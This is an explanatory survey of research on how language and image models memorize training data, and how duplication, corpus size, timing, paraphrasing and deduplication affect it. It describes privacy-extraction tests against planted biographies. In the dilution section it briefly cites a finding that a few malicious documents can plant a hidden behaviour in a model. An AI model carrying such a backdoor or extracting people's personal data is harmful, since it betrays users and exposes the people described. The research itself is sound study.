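Small models miss much of what larger ones memorize, partly because the larger ones memorize more of the rarer text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the sequences memorized by a second set of Pythia models into three groups. "Recitation" covers sequences with at least six copies, "reconstruction" covers simple repeating or counting patterns, and "recollection" covers everything else. Between the 70-million-parameter model and the 12-billion-parameter one, the number of recited sequences grew about fourfold, while the number of recollected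 sequences grew almost fourteenfold.

### Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile

The second set of Pythia models was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Biderman and colleagues found that these models memorized only slightly less than the originals. Prashanth and colleagues list 1.87 million memorized sequences for the largest deduplicated model, about 1.3% of the 146 million sequences in its training run. That rate is about a fifth lower than the original Pythia-12B's 1.62%.

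This is weak evidence about deduplication because the deduplicated corpus was smaller, and the developers went through it one and a half times to match the amount of training in the other run. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the additional exposure may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication.

Deduplication also left many repeated passages in place. About 84% of the sequences memorized by the largest model trained on the deduplicated data had at least six copies. Prashanth and colleagues' examples include a list of standard Java method names with 18,963 copies.

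### Copied text is often simple text

Much of the heavily copied text in the Pile consists of licences, legal notices and code for web pages. Such text tends to be formulaic, so a model may learn it more easily than ordinary prose with the same number of copies. If so, the log-linear curve reflects the simplicity of the text as well as the number of copies.

Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that learn to fill in words deleted from a text, completed more of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196. The difference was too large to be chance. When the researchers read the sequences, they found that most of those in the lower range were mainly blank space.

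But simplicity alone cannot explain the curve for GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Many of the passages it completed were number sequences or repeated phrases. Others, such as a passage from Eisenhower's speech on the military-industrial complex, were probably in GPT-2's own training data, so even 6% may overstate how much a model can complete without having seen the text.

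Cooper and colleagues made a closer comparison with OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025. They tested it on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the first group and about 1.8% of the second, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memorization could be text that is predictable anyway. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced 0.74% and at most 0.04%. A long exact match is therefore good evidence of memorization, at least for encyclopedia text.

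*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites work in which models completed texts that had never appeared word for word in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that such experiments overlook near-duplicates, which may have taught the model almost the same text. Counting only exact copies also misses these near-duplicates.

A text's simplicity may affect how many copies a model needs to memorize it. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, studied this using Carlini and colleagues' sample and models. Arnold sorted 150-token passages into those with fewer than 10 copies, 10 to 99, and 100 to 999, then compared memorization with *intrinsic dimension* within each group. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions a text's tokens occupy when another model represents them as points in space. A privacy notice scored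 about 2, and a travel description of a lakeside town about 9.

Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, models of every size memorized the simpler ones more often. Between 10 and 99 copies, this pattern weakened in the large models and slightly reversed in the small ones. Above 100 copies, complexity made almost no difference. This suggests that simplicity matters most for rare text and that enough repetition can overcome complexity. But passages in the lowest group had anywhere from one to nine copies, so the simpler ones may also have had more copies.

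*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the texts that a model memorized in all three of its training runs. Standard compression software could shrink these texts more than other training text. These texts were also more predictable to the model, but that is weaker evidence, because memorizing a text makes it predictable.

Prashanth and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how much each factor contributes to memorization. Copy count helped predict memorization for sequences with up to five copies, but hardly helped above that. The log-linear curve, by contrast, keeps rising to 900 copies. The two results probably differ because the statistical models also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Copying lowers a text's perplexity, so perplexity would already account for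 much of the effect of copying.

Such adjustments can only account for differences that researchers think to measure. The Hubble models' developers used a more reliable method, choosing texts at random and inserting each one into the training data a known number of times.

### Predictions for a group and for a single text

If the model, corpus and prompt length stay the same, the number of copies can be a good predictor of the share of a large group of passages that is extractable. With samples of 1,000 passages, chance alone moves that share by only about three percentage points either way. But the number of copies can be a very poor predictor of whether a single passage is extractable. In the test where GPT-Neo completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies, a prediction that a particular passage was extractable would have been wrong 46% of the time.

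Carlini and colleagues give examples of passages with thousands of copies that the largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce. One was an advertisement for renting dumpsters, with 5,652 copies. The corpus contained many slightly different versions of the advertisement, and the model continued with different wording. Another was a software licence, which the model completed correctly except for the symbols that mark each line as a comment. A prompt that several texts share can have several correct continuations, but greedy decoding produces only one. When Carlini and colleagues accepted any continuation that occurred in the corpus after the same prompt, the share of passages with 100 copies that counted as reproduced rose from 15.8% to 32.6%.

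The model also completed some passages that had only two or three copies. Several were lists of computer code that followed an obvious pattern. One, with three copies, began with a notice specific to the Boston Consulting Group's website and ended with a standard equal-opportunity statement. The ending that the model had to produce was common even though the full passage was rare, so a copy count depends on where the counted passage begins and ends.

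Researchers have had some success predicting memorization without copy counts. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) chose 128 sequences, half of which a Pythia model had memorized. Each half contained equal numbers of sequences with up to five copies and with more than five, so knowing which of these groups a sequence belonged to could not help predict whether it was memorized. Less than a tenth of the way through training, the model's loss alone was enough to classify 84.4% of the sequences correctly as memorized or not. Adding measures of how training updates affected each sequence raised this to 90.6%, and later in training to 96.1%.

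Those measures also suggest why some texts need more copies than others to be memorized. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the heavily copied sequences, so it had to keep relearning them. This happened much less with the rare sequences that it memorized.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the classifier would work in practice, because half of the test sequences were memorized and the real proportion is far smaller. If a model memorizes 1.6% of its training sequences and the classifier mislabels 4% of the memorized sequences and 4% of the rest, only about 28% of the sequences it flags will be memorized. The label "memorized" is also not entirely stable. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from Biderman and colleagues' list, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

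When a model sees the copies may also matter. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, cites evidence that they absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through. Earlier work on Pythia found that a sequence's place in the training order made no difference to whether the model memorized it. *Position* still lists predicting which sequences a model will memorize as an open problem.

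## Hubble: text planted a known number of times

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided the main weakness of the Pile studies by making their own copies. They trained the Hubble models, a family of open language models, on web text to which they had added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. For smaller sets of texts, they used only 0, 1, 16 and 256.

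### Why the random draw matters

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model completes 60% of passages with 256 copies and 5% of passages with one. In the Pile, part of that gap could exist because heavily copied text is often simple. If a random draw decides which passages get 256 copies, the two groups differ only by chance in their mix of easy and difficult text, and in every other property of the text, measured or not. A gap too large for chance must then come from the number of copies.

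The texts randomly assigned zero copies show how well a model does on similar text it has never seen. This matters for the biographies, most of which follow a single template. Models trained on some of them also gave the others a higher probability, because they had learned the template.

Wei and colleagues also trained standard models on the same web text without the planted texts. A membership test on these models should not distinguish texts assigned 256 copies from texts assigned none. They checked this with a test based on the model's loss, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. For the larger standard model, the scores for three kinds of text ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The scores furthest from 0.5 came from the groups assigned 64 and 256 copies, which contain the fewest texts.

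Randomly assigning the number of copies does not isolate the effect of each text's copies if planting one text also teaches the model another. In ELLie, a set of questions about sentences with words left out, many questions share their first sentence, and some were randomly assigned 16 copies and others none. The models trained on planted text answered more than half of the zero-copy questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of corpus size.

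### The models and the planted text

The web text came from DCLM, a filtered and deduplicated corpus based on Common Crawl. If a planted passage was already in the web text, the training data would contain more copies of it than the number drawn for it, so the researchers removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted texts, less than 0.002% of the total. When a very short text, such as a test question, already occurred in the corpus, they left out that text instead of removing the matching web documents. The search looked for long exact matches, so it may have missed some edited versions.

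The core of the project is eight models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of size and training length has a standard model and one trained on planted text. The smaller corpus is the first part of the larger one, and both received the same planted texts, with the same number of copies of each.

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
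|---|---|---|
| Planted share of all tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Training sequences with planted text | 1.67% | 0.34% |
| Updates to the model's weights | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average gap between copies, for a text with 16 copies | 3,000 updates | about 15,000 updates |

Wei and colleagues inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents, with at most one copy in any training sequence of 2,048 tokens. The planted text did not make the models worse on general tests. They trained three more 1B models to see whether the kinds of planted text affected one another. Each of these models had planted text for only one risk: copyright, privacy or leaked test questions. Each behaved like the model trained on all three kinds when tested on its own kind.

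### Larger models need fewer copies

The membership tests on the two models trained on 500 billion tokens give the clearest numbers. The table shows how well each model's loss alone distinguishes texts with a given number of copies from texts with none, measured by AUC. The book passages come from little-read books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the test questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

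| Copies | Passages, 1B | Passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Questions, 1B | Questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On book passages, the 8B model reached the same score with 16 copies as the 1B model did with 64. The pattern was similar for biographies and test questions. The number of layers had a smaller effect. Among 1B models with the same number of parameters, those with more layers memorized slightly more.

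With 16 copies, planted biographies were much easier to identify from the 8B model's loss than planted book passages were, even though copy counts were drawn the same way for both. A copy count that is safe for one type of text may therefore not be safe for another.

With a single copy, the membership tests score close to guessing, but in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, planting a question and its answer once raised average accuracy on three sets of test questions. An average over a thousand questions can reveal an effect far too small to show whether the model has seen any particular question. The membership tests are also fairly weak because they use only the finished model and not the many reference models that Hayes and colleagues trained.

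### Dilution

The 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion in nearly every test when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution. They conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and note that Bordt and colleagues had already found the same effect for leaked test questions.

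If memorization depended only on relative frequency, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion, since both amount to one copy per 6.25 billion tokens. Hubble has no texts with 80 copies, but it has texts with 64 and 256. The model trained on 500 billion tokens would then memorize texts with 64 copies slightly less well than the model trained on 100 billion memorizes texts with 16, and texts with 256 copies considerably better.

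The results support the direction of this prediction but do not establish the factor of five. In the larger corpus, memorization rises more slowly with the number of copies, but Wei and colleagues do not estimate how much more slowly. Making the corpus five times as large could have the same effect as dividing the number of copies by five, or only by two. Some tests cannot settle this because their scores reach or come close to the maximum with too few copies. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the 8B model already outputs biographical details almost every time in the easiest test. With 64 copies in the larger one, the membership score for biographies is 1.00.

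A simple calculation shows when relative frequency alone would decide. Suppose each copy adds one unit to the model's memory of a text, and a fraction ρ of that memory is left when the next copy arrives. After *k* copies, the total is:

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − ρᵏ) / (1 − ρ)

In the example, the copies are about 3,000 updates apart in both corpora, so ρ should be about the same. If the model keeps half of its memory between copies, the total is 2.0 after 16 copies and still 2.0 after 80, so only relative frequency matters. If it keeps 95%, the total is 11.2 after 16 copies and 19.7 after 80, so the text in the larger corpus leaves a much stronger memory. Real training is more complicated, but there too, relative frequency alone can determine how strong the memory is only if the model forgets quickly enough that the earliest copies no longer matter.

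### Early and late copies

To measure forgetting, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and planted all the copies within one part of each run. Two models received them in the first or second half of training, and the other four received them in one of the quarters.

The model that received the copies in the first quarter of training had not memorized the texts by the end. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than the one whose copies were spread over the whole run. In tests during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked at the last copy, and then declined.

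This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a sequence's position in Pythia's training order made no difference to whether the model memorized it. The results probably differ because a sequence duplicated in the Pile usually has other copies elsewhere in the training run, so moving one copy changes little if another soon follows. In the Hubble experiment, three-quarters of the training contained no copies.

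In this experiment, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, changed along with the time since the last copy. Like most developers, Wei and colleagues reduced the rate as training went on. It was still at roughly 90% of its peak when the first quarter of training ended, so later training could overwrite a great deal. By the start of the last quarter, it had fallen to about 25% of its peak. Text planted early might last longer under a different schedule.

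The last-quarter model and the evenly spread one differ in both the timing and the spacing of the copies, because packing the copies into a quarter of the run puts them four times as close together. The first-quarter and last-quarter models differ only in timing.

### Personal details

Most of the planted biographies describe fictional people. Each gives a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and long identification code. Wei and colleagues tested whether someone who already knew part of a biography could use the model to get the rest. In the easiest test, the person knows everything except one detail and checks which of ten candidates the model assigns the highest probability. In the hardest test, the person knows only the name.

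With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8B model's success rate was close to 100% when the person knew most of the other details, but much lower when they knew only the name. Results were similar for real biographical sentences from European Court of Human Rights judgments when the model saw the text before the missing detail.

The easiest test overstates what a stranger could learn, but it realistically represents an attacker who already holds a partial record. The tests differ partly because a nearly complete biography matches what the model saw in training, while a name followed by a question about the identification code does not. The model could often produce the code after the full preceding text, but given only the name, it never did and wrote a generic statement instead. Email addresses were easy to obtain in every test, perhaps because they contain the person's first name. A model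 can therefore reveal one detail from a document and fail to produce another, even though it saw both equally often.

A model can answer some questions correctly without having memorized the answers. The standard models were not trained on the biographies, but they could often predict a person's nationality from their name.

The researchers used the chats to test for a less direct kind of leak. Each chat came from a person who had been given a short character description, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, and only the chat went into the training data. When the researchers gave the 8B model a description and ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave it a username and ten descriptions, it did little better than chance, so testing only in that direction could have missed the leak.

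### Loss, exact extraction and popular books

How many copies a model needs to memorize a text depends on what counts as memorization. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted 4 times than on passages that weren't planted. In the test of exact extraction, where the model had to continue a 50-token prompt with the correct next 100 tokens, a difference appeared only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues warn that such a number is unlikely to settle a copyright dispute by itself.

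The researchers had expected models to memorize passages from popular books more readily than those from obscure ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. They compared Project Gutenberg books downloaded more than 5,000 times with books downloaded fewer than 100 times. The 1B models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8B models memorized the popular books only slightly better. The researchers had removed matching text from the corpus and given both groups the same range of copy counts. On the real web, popular books also have more copies, so this result suggests that copying may account for most of any tendency of models to memorize them more readily.

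Planted test questions show that this kind of memorization can be narrow. WinoGrande is a set of paired questions in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. The models answered planted questions more accurately than questions from unplanted pairs, but they answered the reworded versions of planted questions less accurately. They seem to have given the memorized answer to the reworded question, where it was wrong. When the researchers planted questions in a multiple-choice format and tested the models on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, planting more copies could lower accuracy.

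### Paraphrased biographies

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated copies of each biography with different paraphrases. A biography that had 64 copies, for example, now had 64 paraphrases written by another language model. A program checked that every paraphrase kept all the personal details.

The 8B model trained on these versions still reproduced the details. In the easiest test, its success rate was 89%, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the tester knew only the name, the model trained on paraphrases had the higher success rate, at least for texts with many versions. Varied wording seems to tie a detail to the person, whereas repeating one string ties it to the words around it. The 1B model trained on paraphrases was less vulnerable, and the researchers could not get it to write out the details.

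Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on MMLU questions, where models trained on paraphrased versions did no better than guessing on the originals. This may be because the models had little ability to answer such questions in the first place. The standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

A developer who removes exact duplicates can therefore stop a model from reciting a biography but still fail to protect the person it describes. Counting exact copies would also have badly underestimated the risk, because each paraphrase would have counted as a separate text with one copy.

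### Fill-in-the-middle training

Hubble models process text from left to right. Many coding models, including StarCoder and Code Llama, also train on rearranged documents so that they can fill in gaps. This method, called fill-in-the-middle, cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end. The sentence "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday" might become "The mayor opened", "on Monday", "the new bridge", with markers between the parts.

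To test how this rearranged format affects memorization, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens each. One model trained on all of its text in the usual left-to-right order. For the other, half of the web documents and all of the planted text were in the rearranged format. The planted text was 33,720 excerpts from Project Gutenberg books, divided into twelve groups that appeared in training between 1 and 128 times. The groups were equally predictable, on average, to a model that had never trained on the excerpts. Each time an excerpt recurred in the rearranged format, the cuts fell in different places.

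They tested ten places in every excerpt, giving the model 100 tokens and computing the probability that it would generate the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable passages (about 1.0% of those tested), and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230 (about 0.7%).

The two models also responded differently to extra copies. In the left-to-right model, each extra copy raised the extractable share by less than the one before, as in the log-linear curve for the Pile. The groups here were matched for predictability, so that curve probably doesn't arise only because people copy simple text more often. In the fill-in-the-middle model, the extractable share started lower but rose roughly in a straight line, and by 128 copies it was higher than in the left-to-right model. For longer passages, it took more copies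 for the fill-in-the-middle model to overtake the left-to-right one.

Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that left-to-right copies all reinforce the same long sequence, while rearranged copies spread the learning over many partial versions. Their other measurements fit this explanation. The fill-in-the-middle model reproduced slightly more of the wording overall, but it assigned high probability to long exact passages less often. The same number of copies can lead to different amounts of extraction in two models of the same size trained on almost the same text.

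Both models recalled the beginnings of excerpts much better than passages chosen at random, so testing only beginnings would overstate the risk of copying for the rest of the text.

### Diluting sensitive text and placing it early

Wei and colleagues recommend reducing memorization by training on a larger corpus and placing sensitive text early in the run. Both methods worked in their experiments but are harder to apply in practice.

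Dilution worked because the number of copies stayed the same while the corpus grew. A developer who enlarges a corpus by adding web crawls will often add more copies of the same pages. If the copies grow as fast as the corpus, the text's relative frequency does not fall. Developers also tend to train larger models on larger corpora. On the book passages, the 8B model needed about a quarter as many copies as the 1B model. Even if a corpus five times as large fully offset a fivefold increase in copies, moving from a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens to an 8B model trained on 500 billion would leave the risk roughly unchanged.

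Dilution may also fail for some kinds of planted text. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of malicious documents needed to give a model a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant as the corpus grows.

To place sensitive text early in training, a developer has to know which text is sensitive, and can often delete it instead. The method makes more sense for material that is useful but risky to reproduce, such as books. The developer also has to find every copy, because a single group of copies late in training could cause the model to memorize the text again. Some text has to come last, so the method partly moves the risk from one set of documents to another.

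A developer who finds sensitive text only after training has worse options. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of "unlearning" on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. They tried to remove half of the texts with 256 copies and preserve the other half. All three could weaken the model's memory of the targeted texts, but they also damaged its memory of the texts it was supposed to keep.

These experiments are small by commercial standards. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the longest Hubble run. If memorization still depended on relative frequency at that scale, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. Nobody has tested this, and the largest Llama 3 models have far more parameters than the largest Hubble models, which have 8 billion. The evidence on timing is even more limited, because it comes from six models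 that each had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, and they may also take longer to forget it.

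## C4 and DALL·E 2: what removing copies before training achieved

The Hubble experiments added copies to a corpus, whereas developers usually remove them. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured the effect of removing copies from C4. They removed repeated text in two ways, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and trained a third on the original. Without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated text copied roughly a tenth as much as the third model. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, call deduplication standard practice and cite this experiment as foundational evidence for it.

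C4's compilers had already removed identical paragraphs, but a great deal of repetition remained. In the best-known example, Lee and colleagues found 61,036 copies of a 61-word passage in the training data, or about one for every 6,000 documents, and another 61 in the validation set, the text held back for testing. The passage is the end of one sentence followed by a complete second one, though the paper's abstract calls it a single sentence. It offers advice on wedding designs in clumsy English. The words before it probably varied from page to page, which would explain why removing identical paragraphs missed it.

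### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

The first method uses a suffix array to delete repeated passages from inside documents. Lee and colleagues illustrate the array with the word "banana", which has six possible starting points. Sorted by the text that follows, they are:

| Text from the starting point to the end | Starting letter | Letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
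| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

A program can find every repeat by going down the list once and comparing neighbours. If it looks for repeats of at least three letters, it finds only "ana", which starts at letters 2 and 4.

For C4, the program joined all the documents into one long sequence and looked for repeats of at least 50 tokens. Repeats of fewer than ten tokens are common in ordinary English, but Lee and colleagues found no accidental repeats among the 25-token matches they read, and they doubled that length to be safe. Building the array took less than 12 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and removing the repeats took less than an hour more.

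When two documents share a passage this long, the method deletes it from one and keeps the rest of that document. Lee and colleagues warn that the deleted passage may credit a source, in which case the model could learn the content without the attribution.

### Finding near-duplicate documents with MinHash

The second method deletes whole documents. It compares five-word shingles using 450 buckets of 20 MinHash values, which gives a pair with a resemblance of 0.8 a 99.5% chance of being flagged. It then counts a flagged pair as a match only if its true resemblance and edit similarity are both above 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, it divides the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer document, then subtracts the result from one. It keeps one document from each cluster of matches.

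MinHash and the suffix array catch different kinds of copying. MinHash misses a short passage shared by two long pages, but it does better on pages generated from a template, such as C4's flight advertisements, in which the cities and months change every few words. Such pages can be nearly identical without sharing the 50 consecutive tokens that the suffix array needs to find a match. The suffix array found no match for 23% of the documents that MinHash removed from C4.

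MinHash identified 3.04% of C4's documents as near-duplicates, and the suffix array identified 7.18% of its tokens as repeated passages. Both figures were much higher for RealNews, a corpus of news articles, at 13.63% of documents and 19.4% of tokens. Most of C4's near-duplicate clusters contained two documents, but the largest contained 250,933.

### How much the models copied

Lee and colleagues had each model generate 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. They counted a generated token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. They then repeated the test, prompting the models with the first 32 tokens of documents with and without near-duplicates. The table shows the share of generated tokens that were copied after one pass through the training data.

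| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate documents removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Validation document with duplicates in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

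When the models generated text without a prompt, removing near-duplicate documents from the training data reduced copying by a factor of ten, and removing repeated passages reduced it by a factor of fourteen. After a second pass through the data, the factors were about six and nine. Lee and colleagues trained only one large model on each version of the corpus, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

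Removing 3% of the documents eliminated about 90% of the unprompted copying, so most of that copying must have come from a small part of the corpus. The original model copied a lot of advertising. One passage, a sales pitch inviting readers to discuss a project with customer service staff, occurred 5,497 times in C4. A few of the copied passages occurred only once or twice.

When the prompt came from a training document without duplicates, 0.42% of the model's output was copied from the training data, and removing near-duplicate documents did not change that. Removing repeated passages halved the share, probably because a document with no near-duplicate can still contain a passage found elsewhere. The 0.42% overstates how much the model recited these documents. When the prompt came from a validation document without duplicates, which the model had never seen, 0.25% of its output was still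 copied from somewhere in the training data.

The deduplicated models still copied more when the prompt came from a document that had once had duplicates than when it came from a unique document. The rate was about 8 times as high in the model trained without near-duplicate documents, and 26 times as high in the one trained without repeated passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed. Some near-copies fall just below the thresholds for removal, and text that people copy is often easy to predict anyway.

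Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text. On Wikipedia articles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without repeated passages had a perplexity almost three points lower than the model trained on the original C4. When the researchers trained smaller models three times from different random starting points, perplexity varied by only about one point.

### The effect of a single document

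Deduplicating C4 made almost no difference to counterfactual memorization, the effect of leaving a single document out of training. For a document *x*, it is the difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding words. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* estimated this for about 2.1 million documents from C4 by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of them. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models, so the same 400 models could be used for every document.

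The study compared C4 with the version from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicate documents, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. The highest-scoring documents were mostly unaffected. In the three corpora studied, these tend to be unusual documents, such as tables, text in capital letters or pages in several languages. Documents generated from templates usually have low scores. Near-duplicates were still easy to find in the deduplicated corpus, including placeholder pages on an alumni website that differed in little more than the person's name and school.

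The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured the total amount of copying. Suppose an advertisement has 5,000 copies, each with a score close to zero because removing one leaves the others. If a developer deletes 4,999 of them before training, the model reproduces the advertisement far less often. The remaining copy's score may rise, because it is now the only document from which the model can learn the text. A document that was already unique keeps roughly the same score.

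Even a few copies are enough to keep this measure from detecting memorization. If a document has nine duplicates, a random quarter of the corpus will include at least one of them 92% of the time. Most models trained "without" the document were therefore still trained on its text.

The experiment was also unlikely to detect the change that Lee and colleagues found. Its documents make up less than 1% of C4, so most duplicated pages would have had few or none of their copies in the sample. The models had only 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, so even a unique document had many chances to be memorized.

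A later experiment found both patterns in the same models. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, further trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, each on a random half of a small set of questions and answers. Most of the answers were unique, but 100 appeared in five versions that differed by a word or so. Training on an answer lowered a model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the answers with near-duplicates were much easier to extract. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct wording, the models' responses to the questions scored 0.36 for answers with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique answers.

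### Later estimates for text

Lee and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction, but later work gives reasons not to expect the same elsewhere. The largest Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile memorized only about a fifth less than the same-size model trained on the original Pile.

Part of the difference may come from how researchers choose their prompts. Suppose 3% of prompts come from documents with duplicates and the rest from unique documents. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, removing near-duplicate documents would reduce the average copying rate from about 1.5% to 0.5%, a factor of three. If all the prompts came from unique documents, it would not reduce copying.

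Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the more drastic step of removing every exact copy of a passage. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token sequences that a model could complete when given the first half. They then deleted all exact occurrences of those sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

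Near-duplicates and shorter shared passages remained in the data, and some sequences followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that matched only part of a sequence, the share fell to about 1%. Their test required only 25 correct tokens, half the length that Lee and colleagues used, so it counted more text that a model could guess. Still, a developer cannot rely on deleting every exact copy of a passage to keep a model from producing it. Ordinary deduplication offers even weaker protection because it deliberately keeps one copy.

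### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, provides a second test of deduplication. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a written prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that earlier versions sometimes reproduced training images. The company generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data, compared each with the caption's original image, and inspected the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%.

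Nearly all of the copied images were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include drawings of the same clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock, three o'clock, and so on.

OpenAI used a neural network to find images that looked alike and kept one from each group. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images would have taken a great deal of computation, so the company first sorted similar images into clusters and compared only images in the same cluster. In a trial on part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed some pairs because the two images fell in different clusters. Repeating the sorting five times on different random samples moved the cluster boundaries and raised the share found to 97%.

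Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI had worried that this would make the model worse, since near-identical pictures of a clock might help it learn to show different times. But human evaluators slightly preferred the images from the model trained on deduplicated data.

OpenAI then repeated the test with 50,000 captions and found no copies. It also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image from a different caption, and again found none. If the rate of copying for such captions had been above about one in 17,000, the test would probably have found at least one copy. But the test used only one image per caption, so it provides little evidence about what someone could extract by trying the same caption hundreds of times. OpenAI called deduplication "a good first step".

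### Stable Diffusion

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) ran a more persistent search for memorized images on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Its training images came from LAION-2B, and *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 700 million of that collection's two billion images are duplicates. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the picture as probably memorized and compared it with the original.

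The researchers recovered 94 images using an automatic similarity measure and another 13 by eye. Most had at least 100 copies in the training data. More than half were photographs of a recognizable person, and many of the others were products, logos or posters. The researchers searched only among duplicated images, so the results don't show how often the model copies an image that occurs once. The search recovered only about one in 3,300 of the most duplicated images, so having many copies in the training data is far from enough to make an image recoverable.

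The developers of Stable Diffusion deduplicated the training images for version 2. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that version 1 produced 71 exact copies of training images and version 2 produced 4. The number of copies that differed from a training image in only one region, such as a shop's photograph of a carpet with the carpet in another colour, fell only from 45 to 21. These photographs are much like OpenAI's clocks, but Stable Diffusion's developers searched for duplicates with a different method, which apparently missed many of them. The two versions also differed in other ways, so deduplication may not explain the whole change.

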